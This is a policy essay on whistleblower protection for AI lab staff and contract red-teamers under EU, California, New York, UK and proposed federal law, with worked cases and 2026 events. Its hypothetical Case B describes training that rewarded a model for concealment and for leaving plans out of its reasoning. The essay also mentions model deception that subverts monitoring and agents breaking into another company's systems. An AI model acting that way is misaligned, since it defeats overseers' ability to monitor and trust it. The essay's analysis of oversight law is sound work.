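EU law is unusual in making adversarial testing a legal duty. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to conduct and document this testing, reduce serious risks, and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Poor testing can therefore be a breach in itself. But the Directive still does not cover reports of dangers that involve no breach, and a red-teamer in San Francisco would struggle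 to use a European country's employment law against an American company.

New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, avoids both of California's gaps by covering individual contractors and protecting reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" even if the employer has broken no law. LawAI notes that a threat of significant harm to one person can be enough. British law also protects workers, including some contractors, who report a likely danger to any individual's health or safety.

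| Law | Who has protection | What they can report | Belief required |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Employees | Violations of law | Reasonable cause |
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | Reasonable cause |
| Federal bill (pending in July 2026) | Employees and independent contractors, current or former | Violations of federal law; poor responses to specific dangers; security lapses | Reasonable belief |
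| EU Directive with the AI Act | Nearly anyone with a work connection | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | Reasonable grounds |
| New York, section 740 | Employees and individual contractors | Violations of law; specific dangers to public health or safety | Reasonable belief |

### Case A: the contractor and the open sandbox

The contractor in Case A has found a live internet connection in a sandbox that was supposed to be sealed. Section 1102.5 does not protect the contractor, because it covers only employees. It probably would not cover the report even if an employee had made it, because it protects reports of legal violations and the company has broken no law.

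SB 53 also excludes the contractor, because a "covered employee" must be an employee. A red-teamer on a staffing agency's payroll could argue that the definition applies to them, since it refers to "an employee" without specifying an employee of the developer. The amendment history below counts against this argument.

A salaried colleague on the safety team who reported the same connection would have only a slightly stronger case. The colleague could argue that a model without safeguards might carry out a cyberattack with no human oversight, which is plausible after the break-ins of 2026. But the harm might be too small to qualify, because nothing in the published accounts of those break-ins suggests 50 serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage. The colleague would have a much stronger case if a large developer's published framework had promised sealed sandboxes, since breaking that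 promise would violate SB 53.

The federal bill would cover the contractor as an "independent contractor" if the developer is the one paying. Whether it would cover the report depends on how the company built the sandbox. If the sandbox holds a copy of the model's files, an open connection "could potentially allow" someone to steal them, so it meets the bill's definition of an AI security vulnerability. If the model runs elsewhere and the sandbox holds only the tools it uses, no one could steal the model through the connection. The definition then doesn't cover the contractor's concern, which is that the connection exposes the public to the model.

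The contractor could cite the wording about failing to respond to a danger, but at the time of discovery the company hasn't yet failed to respond, because nobody has told it. The contractor would have stronger protection after a manager had ignored the first warning, which is backwards if the aim is to get people to speak early.

In the EU, the Directive would cover the contractor, who could argue that an open sandbox breaches the duty to reduce serious risks or keep the model secure. The company could answer that the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model reaches the market. New York's law looks the most promising of those in force, but the contractor would still need to connect the open sandbox to health or safety. That would be easier if the model could reach a hospital's network than if it could only deface websites.

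### Case B: the employee and the missing finding

In Case B, the safety report gives an improved robustness score but omits the finding that training rewarded concealment. California's law is much more useful here because, if the company is a frontier developer, the employee can report a suspected "materially false or misleading statement" under section 1102.5, whatever their job title.

The employee doesn't have to know whether anyone left the finding out deliberately. An honest and reasonable omission wouldn't violate SB 53, but the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe there was a violation. The harder requirement is that the statement be about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. A score that the company cites as evidence that its model will stay under control would probably qualify, but a score for resisting rude requests wouldn't.

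There may be a second violation. SB 53's list of critical safety incidents includes a model using deception to subvert its developer's monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. No one has to be hurt for this to count. If the concealment in Case B fits that description, the company had to report it within 15 days of discovering it. Specialists could easily disagree about whether leaving a plan out of written reasoning amounts to deception, but the employee's belief only has to be reasonable.

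If all the company's models fall below the computing threshold, neither argument applies. The employee would then have to rely on some other violation, such as fraud against investors or customers.

The federal bill covers this case less well than Case A. A breach of SB 53 is a breach of state law, so it isn't by itself an "AI violation". The employee could argue that the company failed to respond to a danger, but a model's general tendency to hide things may not be "specific" enough. The EU's AI Act fits better, because a provider that leaves this result out of its records may have failed to document its adversarial testing properly. However, that argument applies to the records the Act requires, not to the public report itself.

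A contractor who made the discovery in Case B would have the least protection, because California's law would not cover the contractor and the federal bill, even if enacted, would probably not cover the report.

### How contractors lost their cover in SB 53

Earlier drafts of SB 53 covered contractors. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists their removal among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. As a result, according to the analysis, the whistleblower provisions do not protect third parties "such as red-teamers or auditors".

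The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, traced the change to amendments made between 2 and 5 September, days before the final votes. Earlier drafts had also covered board members and every employee, whatever their role. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told the paper that he couldn't recall the details of the late changes, and his office declined to name the people involved. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, complained that the final version protected "only certain people that work in certain parts of an AI company".

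SB 53's protection for warnings of danger applies to a "foreseeable and material risk" of catastrophic harm, and the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the risk exists. Part of the paper's criticism therefore goes too far, because it reported that employees have protection only if harm has already happened or if they correctly predict a catastrophe. Most of the critical safety incidents on the law's list do require actual harm, but that list determines which employees the law covers and what companies must report. Wiener was right to tell the paper that the law covers warnings before harm occurs. Although other changes to the bill narrowed the law, one broadened it by lowering the threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, in an earlier draft described by LawAI, to more than 50.

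The exclusion of contractors is harder to defend. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that if too many people had these protections, more might use them unfairly against companies. He also mentioned the companies' concern for their trade secrets. But contract red-teamers have already seen the secrets, so denying them protection makes them less likely to take a concern to the attorney general without making the secrets any safer.

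Congress has faced a similar problem before. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects people at publicly traded companies who report shareholder fraud. Gitau and colleagues report that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under the act, many because the complainant worked for a subsidiary. Grassley and other senators protested, and in 2010 Congress extended the law to subsidiaries. The Supreme Court later held that it also covers contractors' employees. Grassley's AI bill covers independent contractors from the start but still leaves a gap for people who work for outside evaluators.

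### The case for protecting warnings about lawful danger

The main argument for going beyond violations of law runs roughly as follows:

1. Some conduct at AI companies is seriously dangerous but breaks no law.
2. Insiders often learn of it before anyone else, and outsiders may not learn of it at all.
3. Some of those insiders will stay silent if their employer can lawfully fire them for speaking.
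4. Someone who receives the warning can do something useful with it.
5. Protecting such warnings costs companies and the public less than the silence does.

If all five are true, the law should protect these warnings.

*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) uses a hypothetical to argue that dangerous conduct can be lawful. A company's own tests show that a new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, misrepresents the test results in public, and releases the model. At the time of writing, Bullock and Arnold considered it highly uncertain whether the company had broken any law. SB 53 has since narrowed this gap by making the misrepresentation unlawful for frontier developers in California. A company that released the same model but kept quiet about the details might still be acting lawfully, depending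 on the commitments in its framework.

The claim about insiders is plausible because outsiders see little of this testing. Ganz and Koch cite figures from other industries, where whistleblowers expose about 40% of fraud and internal audits 16.5%. These figures support the claim only loosely, because fraud is illegal and accountants generally recognize it, while a dangerous training run may look ordinary even to the person running it.

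There is less direct evidence that legal protection changes what people do. In 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that "ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity". They were concerned about this gap in protection but spoke up anyway. The people it silenced are hard to count because they did not come forward.

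The claim that someone can act on the warning is the weakest of the five. LawAI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. An official might read a careful, alarming report and have no power to act on it. SB 53 partly addresses this by letting the attorney general pass reports to the Legislature, the governor and the federal government, who can change the law. It also helps that a protected warning can go to a manager, who needs no legal power to close an open connection.

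On cost, Bullock and Arnold observe that the federal bill would only require companies to refrain from retaliating. Protection of this kind also has a long history, which suggests that such laws are probably workable. Federal employees have it when they report substantial and specific dangers, and railway workers have it when they report hazardous conditions. Illinois extends it to employees in every industry.

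### Objections

Business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet told the Legislature that the trigger for protection was too vague. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that they wanted a "brightline threshold" and argued that people may significantly disagree about which actions are risky in research and development. They preferred existing law, which mostly ties protection to illegal acts.

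They have a point about research, since even the UK's AI Security Institute used to allow live internet access in its tests. But some of the existing protections they cited don't fill the gap. The Labor Code's protection for reports of unsafe working conditions does little for the public, and Sarbanes-Oxley concerns shareholder fraud.

Supporters of stronger protection also dislike vagueness, because a nervous employee will assume that an unclear law doesn't protect them. LawAI worries that people will be discouraged from reporting catastrophic risks because such risks are hard to estimate. Even with SB 53's specific figures of 50 people and $1 billion, an employee can't measure in advance whether a danger meets the threshold. Gitau and colleagues prefer the phrase "substantial and specific danger", which federal courts and agencies have been interpreting for three decades. That seems the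 better answer to the objection, since both sides can consult past cases.

The worry about trade secrets is more serious. LawAI accepts that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company steal a rival's secrets by hiring its staff, and could spread dangerous information. It proposes restricting who may receive the reports. Both SB 53 and the federal bill do this, and neither expressly protects someone who goes to the press. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law.

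A 2016 federal law gives people immunity for revealing trade secrets to the government in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who reports a danger under SB 53 that breaks no law might therefore be protected from dismissal but still be sued over trade secrets in the report. The safest course would be to describe the danger without including the model's code or the attack method, though that may make the report less convincing.

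The last objection is that employees who simply disagree with a company's policy will present their disagreement as a safety warning, and some surely will. Ganz and Koch argue that the law should ignore motive, because employers often use mixed motives to defeat valid claims. The main safeguard against such reports is instead the requirement that a danger be specific. Bullock and Arnold expect that the federal bill wouldn't protect reports about highly speculative future harms.

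An employee who tells the attorney general that the company is racing recklessly towards superhuman AI would probably get no protection, even if they sincerely believe it. A report that the company tested a model without safeguards last Tuesday on a machine connected to the internet would at least be specific.

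## Retaliation, silence agreements and legal remedies

Legal protection does little for an employee who is fired for making a report and can't prove that was the reason. Retaliation means punishing someone because they made a report. The U.S. Senate's AI Whistleblower Protection Act lists dismissal, demotion, suspension, threats, blacklisting and harassment, and also forbids discrimination "in any other manner". It also covers former employees, so a company couldn't blacklist someone who has left for making a report.

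Small penalties can count as retaliation. OSHA's *Know Your Rights*, a guide from the US workplace safety agency, describes a worker who phones the agency about a fire hazard and tells her employer. A few days later the employer refuses to let her swap a shift, though it refuses nobody else. If the phone call was the reason, the employer has broken the law.

### Why outsiders can't tell it from discipline

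Companies may still discipline or fire whistleblowers for other reasons, such as bad work or taking secrets. SQ Magazine reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accused an early engineer of uploading its entire source code to a personal cloud account while in contact with an OpenAI recruiter. A company could lawfully dismiss an employee for such an upload even if they had complained about safety the week before, provided the upload was the real reason.

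Retaliation is often hard to distinguish from legitimate discipline. Suppose the employee in Case B, who found that training had rewarded concealment, emails the training records to a personal account for fear that someone will delete them, and then complains to a manager. The company fires the employee for breaking its security rules. To find out whether this was retaliation, an investigator would need to know whether other people who emailed files home had kept their jobs, and what the managers wrote to one another after the complaint. The company holds all of that evidence. A page of advice to employers in the National Law Review recommends keeping careful records of any discipline. This is sensible for an honest employer, but a dishonest one could use such records to make retaliation look legitimate.

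OpenAI's dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister in January 2026 shows how little outsiders can conclude about whether a firing was retaliation. Beiermeister was vice president of the team that sets rules for using OpenAI's products. Landymore, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, writes in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* that she had told colleagues she opposed a planned mode for sexually explicit conversations. She also thought the company's guardrails against child exploitation material were too weak. OpenAI said it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male employee and that her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. She called the discrimination allegation "absolutely false".

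In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) present the case as part of a pattern of silencing. They may be right, but the public facts fit either account. They also point out that almost nobody can prove such a firing was retaliation, and that her former colleagues will have noticed how hard it is to prove.

### Who has to prove what

Since the employer holds most of the evidence, a great deal depends on which side has to prove its case. SB 53 and the federal bill use much the same sequence:

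1. The employee shows that they made a protected disclosure.
2. They show that the employer knew or suspected this and then took some action against them.
3. They show that the disclosure was a "contributing factor" in that action. The standard is a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not.
4. The burden then shifts. The employer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same thing anyway, for legitimate reasons.

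LawAI notes that a similar reversal applies when any employee in California sues over retaliation for reporting a violation of SB 53. The federal bill's version comes from a law that protects airline workers.

A contributing factor is anything that, alone or with other things, helped bring about the decision, even if it wasn't the main reason. The employee also doesn't have to prove that the employer intended to retaliate. The US Supreme Court held this in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) for whistleblowers suing under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which has the same burdens of proof.

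Some other laws require employees to prove more. Under federal civil rights law, someone who claims retaliation for complaining about discrimination must prove "but-for" causation, meaning that they would have kept their job if they hadn't complained. Suppose a jury is sure that the complaint in Case B played some part in the dismissal, but thinks there's a 60% chance that the company would have fired the employee anyway for emailing the files. The employee loses under the but-for test but wins under the contributing-factor test, because 60% is well short of clear and convincing evidence. Courts don't put a number on that standard, but it means something like "highly probable". A company that had fired the last three people who emailed files home, none of whom had complained about anything, would probably win under both tests.

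Courts have also used a test from a 1973 discrimination case, in which the employer only has to offer a legitimate reason for its action and the employee must then prove that the reason is a pretext. This test works badly at AI companies, because nearly everyone there handles secrets and the employer can usually find a plausible security violation. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the California Supreme Court ruled that the test doesn't apply to claims under section 1102.5.

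Under California's SB 497, courts presume retaliation if an employer acts against a worker within 90 days of certain protected reports, and the employer has to rebut that presumption. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to adopt the same rule. It would help people who are fired soon after they report, but an employer could avoid the presumption by waiting until the 90 days have passed.

None of this helps someone whose report wasn't protected. Under section 1102.5, Beiermeister's worry about child exploitation material might qualify as a report of lawbreaking, but her objection to an adult mode sounds like a disagreement about policy.

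### What a win is worth

An employee who wins under the federal bill would get their job back with the same seniority, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation for other harm, including legal fees. The bill doesn't mention equity, which makes up much of staff compensation at AI companies. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data in which the median engineer at Anthropic receives about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57% of it in equity.

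A hypothetical engineer earns $280,000 a year in salary and another $280,000 a year in new equity. She also holds $2 million in vested equity, which she has already earned. The company fires her for a protected report and cancels the vested equity. She wins her case two years later, having had no other job. By then she has lost $560,000 in salary, $560,000 in new equity and the $2 million in vested equity, a total of $3.12 million. She has also spent $300,000 on lawyers and suffered $100,000 of other harm, but the company has to pay for both, so they don't add to her loss.

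| What the court counts | Award, before fees and other harm | Share of her loss |
|---|---|---|
| Salary, doubled | $1.12 million | 36% |
| Salary, doubled, plus the vested equity | $3.12 million | 100% |
| Salary and new equity, both doubled, plus the vested equity | $4.24 million | 136% |

In the middle row, the doubling only replaces the equity she would have received in those two years, so she is no better off. Gitau and colleagues think the bill probably lets employees recover both kinds of equity, but they warn that there is little case law and that courts have called such losses speculative. They want the bill to name equity explicitly.

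The result also depends on the example's assumptions. If she had found another job, a court would normally subtract those earnings from her back pay, so the doubling might be worth very little. If the company's shares had tripled since she was fired, an award based on their value at that time would leave her $4 million short on the vested equity alone. Reinstatement would restart her salary and equity, but she might be working for the same managers who fired her.

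Cases can also take years. In October 2024, according to OSHA, a federal judge ordered the railway company CSX to reinstate two employees it had illegally fired after they raised safety concerns in 2017, and to pay $453,000. Under the AI bill, an employee would first complain to the Labor Department and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the department made no final decision within 180 days.

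SB 53 offers a faster remedy, which the federal bill lacks. According to the text published by FindLaw, a covered employee can ask a court for a temporary order, which could keep them in their job while the case continues. They need only show reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. The court must also consider the "chilling effect" on colleagues, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. This may be the most valuable remedy in the law, because an employee who keeps their job also keeps earning equity.

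Delay is especially hard on employees whose visas depend on their employer. Someone on an H-1B visa could have to leave the country long before winning their case. Gitau and colleagues propose letting such employees stay and work for up to two years, renewable while their complaint is pending. Retaliation can also reach a whistleblower's family. LawAI points out that SB 53, unlike the EU's directive, doesn't protect relatives, which matters in the Bay Area, where spouses often both work in AI.

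The sums at stake are tiny for a large AI company. California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliating, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. Gitau and colleagues compare a $600,000 payout with the $6 billion that a large AI company might spend on stock compensation each year. The payout would be 0.01% of that amount. They propose a fine of up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue, which would be up to $100 million for a company with revenue of $10 billion.

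### Agreements that buy silence

A company may have no need to retaliate if its staff have already agreed to keep quiet. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a promise not to reveal confidential information. A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise the company, and it can apply even to criticism based entirely on public facts. A clawback clause lets the company cancel equity or take it back. Compulsory arbitration sends disputes to a private arbitrator, so no jury hears them and the public may never learn about them.

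When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. He refused, even though he stood to lose nearly $2 million in vested equity. Sayidali and colleagues write that the company backed down after press coverage and that the law had offered him "scant protection". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the time that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. That may be true, but a threat can work without being carried out if people believe it, and nobody knows how many of Kokotajlo's colleagues had already signed.

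Whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, about OpenAI's agreements. In their letter, which Luskin summarises in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, they alleged that the agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, required the company's approval before staff disclosed information to federal authorities, and made staff give up any reward for whistleblowing. OpenAI claims it has since fixed the agreements.

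In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously. The signatories asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to stop threatening people's vested equity to prevent such criticism. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and for a culture that tolerated open criticism. Their most controversial request was that companies not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. The signatories accepted that companies may protect trade secrets.

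Legislators have acted on only part of this. The Office of Senator Chris Coons, in *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), cited the chilling effect of severance agreements and NDAs as a reason for the bill. The table compares how the bill and two existing rules treat each kind of clause.

| | Ban on reporting to authorities | Ban on public criticism | Clawback of equity | Compulsory arbitration |
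|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Unlawful if it prevents covered employees from making protected reports | Not addressed | Unlawful as punishment for a protected report | Not addressed |
| Federal bill | Cannot override the right to report | Not addressed | Unlawful as punishment for a protected report | Cannot block a retaliation claim |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Unlawful if it impedes reports to the SEC | Not addressed | Unlawful if it impedes reports to the SEC | Not addressed |

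Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises SB 53 for barring only agreements that stop covered employees from making a disclosure. Section 1102.5 partly fills this gap by forbidding workplace rules that prevent any employee from reporting a suspected violation of law to the authorities. California can do little about arbitration because federal law generally overrides state restrictions on it.

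Another weakness of the federal bill is that companies can still ask every new employee to sign a silence agreement, even though they can't enforce it against someone who makes a protected report. Gitau and colleagues argue that most people deterred by such a clause never learn that it is unenforceable. They would add a ban modelled on the SEC's rule, which makes it unlawful to impede a report whether or not anyone was stopped. This seems right, since an employee reading a contract alone is likely to assume that it can be enforced.

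Even the federal bill might not have protected Kokotajlo's equity. It forbids punishing someone for giving information to the authorities or to a manager, whereas OpenAI threatened his equity because he wouldn't sign an agreement. He could have signed and still reported a danger to Congress, since the bill would have overridden the agreement to that extent. But he wanted to be free to warn the public, and the bill doesn't protect public warnings. In June 2026 Senators Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote.

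### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

Two years after OpenAI's retreat, staff at Google DeepMind in Britain discovered that many of them had signed similar agreements. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned on 20 October 2026 over Google's military work, including its cloud computing contract with Israel and a new deal with the Pentagon. She then criticised the company publicly, although her contract banned her from doing so for life. She had always been prepared to lose her job but said the risk of "being sued by Google is different" (Breese, 2026, *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*).

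Her colleagues checked their own contracts. Dozens joined an internal discussion of the clause, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). In early November they were petitioning managers to remove the clause.

In a partial concession, a Google executive told UK staff that the company wouldn't enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that new employees will no longer face restrictions after they leave, but existing contracts remain unchanged. Google also said it has internal channels for safety concerns. In a statement quoted by The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, it said it had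 "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility".

Staff still want Google to amend the contracts they have already signed, and there seems to be little reason to refuse. Google would lose almost nothing by deleting a clause it never intends to use. If it might use the clause, the executive's assurance protects staff less than it appears to, because a future executive could take a different view. One employee told the Washington Post that if the clause isn't enforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people".

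British law already voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. But Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) notes that this doesn't protect all public criticism, and Liguori's objections to lawful military contracts might well fall outside it. A DeepMind red-teamer who wanted to publish a warning about a badly run test would have a stronger claim to protection, but would have to be confident enough in that claim to risk being sued by one of the world's most valuable companies.

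### How much the cost of speaking matters

People who complain about these clauses say that fear keeps them quiet, and some evidence from other industries supports this. In *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied large increases in American unemployment benefits, which reduce the financial harm an employer can do by firing someone without changing whistleblowing law. After these increases, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator.

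When people had less to lose by complaining, the number of violations and penalties rose along with complaints, so at least some of the extra complaints were about real problems. The effects were concentrated in firms where Heese and Pérez-Cavazos judged retaliation more likely, such as those with poor employee relations or weak internal controls. We would have less reason to expect this pattern if benefits had affected complaints for a reason unrelated to retaliation.

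It is unclear how far this applies to AI companies. Unemployment benefits of a few hundred dollars a week would mean little to an engineer who stands to lose $2 million in equity. A clear rule that the company can't take her shares might reduce her fear, but nobody has tested that. She also has less reason than a factory worker to expect a regulator to act on her report. The study is good evidence that workers report more real problems when they stand to lose less from retaliation, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be among AI researchers. Crowd workers hired for red teaming, who earn far less, may be more like the people it covered.

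### The companies' case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to keep secrets. Their model files and source code are worth billions of dollars, and one employee with the right access could take much of it. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* reports that Google has cited "the sensitive nature of our work" to defend non-compete agreements, which stop people from moving to a rival. Adversarial testing strengthens the case for secrecy because its records may contain working attacks.

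Suing after a leak is a poor substitute for preventing one. xAI accused OpenAI of poaching its staff and encouraging them to steal confidential information, and a federal judge dismissed the suit twice. In the second ruling, described in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), the judge said that asking a new employee about past work doesn't amount to encouraging theft. A company could reasonably conclude from this decision that it needs strict rules in place before anyone leaves.

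Red-teamers also need to trust that they can write "this safeguard is useless" in a shared document without a colleague posting it online. If they expect every draft to leak, they will write less down, and managers and outside assessors will have worse records.

These are good arguments for NDAs but much weaker ones for non-disparagement agreements. An NDA already forbids an employee to publish source code or an attack method. A non-disparagement agreement adds only a ban on criticism, such as calling the company careless, which reveals no secret. The usual defence is that both sides want peace after a dispute, which is reasonable if the company pays a departing employee extra for their silence. OpenAI instead threatened to take away equity that Kokotajlo had already earned.

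NDAs can also allow warnings with little loss of security. A contract could let an employee share an attack method only with a short list of named officials and a manager with authority to fix the flaw. The company's secrets would still reach more people than it would like, but those people would have their own duties of confidentiality, and the employee in Case B would have no reason to email the training records home.

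## Where a warning goes: channels, anonymity and rewards

An employee whose warning is protected still has to choose a reporting channel, the route by which the warning reaches someone able to act on it. The person who could quickly close an open sandbox may be the one who left it open, and an official with the power to fine the company may lack the technical knowledge to understand the problem.

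### Managers, hotlines and boards

A fault like the open sandbox in Case A is usually best reported to a manager, who understands the test and can have the connection closed the same day. Managers can generally see the attack records already, so telling one doesn't spread dangerous information. But the manager also learns who complained, and in Case B may be the person who approved the misleading safety report.

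California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to provide a channel that bypasses such a manager, so that covered employees can anonymously report a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. The company must update the person who reported monthly on its investigation, and share reports and responses every quarter with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report. The law doesn't say who should run the channel. Ganz and Koch recommend keeping it independent of executives and the legal team, ideally under the board. This makes sense, since a company's lawyers work for the company and may treat a warning mainly as a legal risk.

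Monthly updates work better for a slow problem like the one in Case B than for an open sandbox. OpenAI's agents took only about three days to get into Hugging Face's systems.

The companies' policies differ in how well they suit warnings about testing. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, published in 2024 a few months after the dispute over its exit agreements, gives staff an anonymous hotline and recognises their right to go to government agencies. Anthropic promised in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles severe risks, that staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy to a designated officer, with a route to the board. It also promised that non-disparagement clauses wouldn't stop anyone from raising safety concerns. The officer at the time was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, who could judge almost any technical report but was hardly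 independent of management. Google's public code of conduct forbids retaliation and offers a helpline, but it deals mostly with ordinary misconduct such as harassment and bribery, and someone used to those complaints might not recognise a dangerous training run.

Some evidence from other industries suggests that internal channels are useful. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) examined close to two million reports that employees of American public companies made through one hotline provider. Companies whose staff used the system more faced fewer serious lawsuits and government fines, and paid less for them. This may be partly because staff at well-run companies trust the hotline more, in which case the hotline itself explains less of the difference. Either way, an AI company shouldn't be very reassured by receiving no internal reports.

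Unlike a hotline, a board can overrule the executives, but its technical skill depends on its members. In 2024 OpenAI gave a board committee the power to delay a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a computer scientist who has published attacks on language models. He could presumably read a red-team log without help, while most company directors would ask the executives to explain it.

### Regulators, politicians and reporters

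California's attorney general can investigate a developer and sue for penalties under SB 53. The office consists mostly of lawyers and would probably need outside help to interpret a training log. Ganz and Koch warn that an agency that receives whistleblower reports may respond weakly without ready access to technical expertise. From 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymized annual summary of covered employees' reports, so the public will at least learn whether anyone is using this route.

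The EU's AI Office opened a reporting tool in November 2025. People can submit reports and answer follow-up questions anonymously over an encrypted connection. The office has technical staff, and since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines, so on paper it is the strongest of the outside recipients. It is also slow. According to Ganz and Koch, who advised on the tool, EU whistleblowing law allows seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give substantive feedback. They argue that deadlines matter because people who expect no action tend not to report.

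Congress can subpoena companies and change the law, so it is the natural place to send warnings about dangers that no law yet covers. Its members vary in how much they want to learn. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes an anonymous senior Democrat on one committee who thought it would be "a waste" to have staff study AI extensively when a special committee could do the work.

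Journalists can publicise a danger even when the company has broken no law. They often protect their sources well, but their job is to publish what they learn. Ganz and Koch would protect public disclosure at least when public health or safety is in imminent danger, and acknowledge that the idea is unprecedented in the United States.

| Recipient | What it can do | Skill to judge a red-teaming report | What it can keep secret |
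|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Fix the fault at once | Usually high | The attack method, but not the reporter's name from the manager |
| Internal anonymous channel | Start an investigation | Depends on who reads the reports | The method, and the name unless details give it away |
| Board | Overrule executives | Varies widely | The method and usually the name |
| California attorney general | Investigate and sue | Probably needs outside experts | SB 53 reports are exempt from public records requests |
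| EU AI Office | Demand documents, test models, impose fines | Has technical staff | The name, through anonymous two-way contact |
| Congress | Hold hearings, issue subpoenas, change the law | Low in many offices | Some material, if members agree to a closed session |
| Press | Create public pressure | Varies by reporter | Usually the name; the method only if editors hold it back |

### Jacob Coxon's warning

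The AI warning that reached the most people in 2026 bypassed company channels and regulators. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation on X on 8 September. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune.

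Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value, though he still held equity in OpenAI. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners later.

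This helps explain why Coxon went to the public. He had no violation to report to the attorney general and no faulty test for a manager to fix. Anthropic would have learned little from an internal complaint, since some of his colleagues openly agreed with him. One of them, Evan Hubinger, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!"

Within days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action, Solender reports. Their proposals included a compulsory "kill switch", a select committee and a pause on advanced AI. But the House had only four more working days before the November elections, and its Republican leaders showed no sign of urgency. The senior Democrat who didn't want staff studying AI also thought Coxon was wrong, and said that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

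The first formal hearing Coxon is known to have addressed was at the New York City Council on 5 October, at the invitation of the Council's speaker, Julie Menin. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, adds that Menin encouraged other current and former employees to come forward, publicly or in confidence.

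Coxon told the Council that it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control" of AI on the current path, and that the companies tended to move fast and fix things later. By then the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI had all said that development needed to slow down (ABC News, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, 2026). The timing suggests that his posts had some influence, though the summer's break-ins had already put the companies under pressure.

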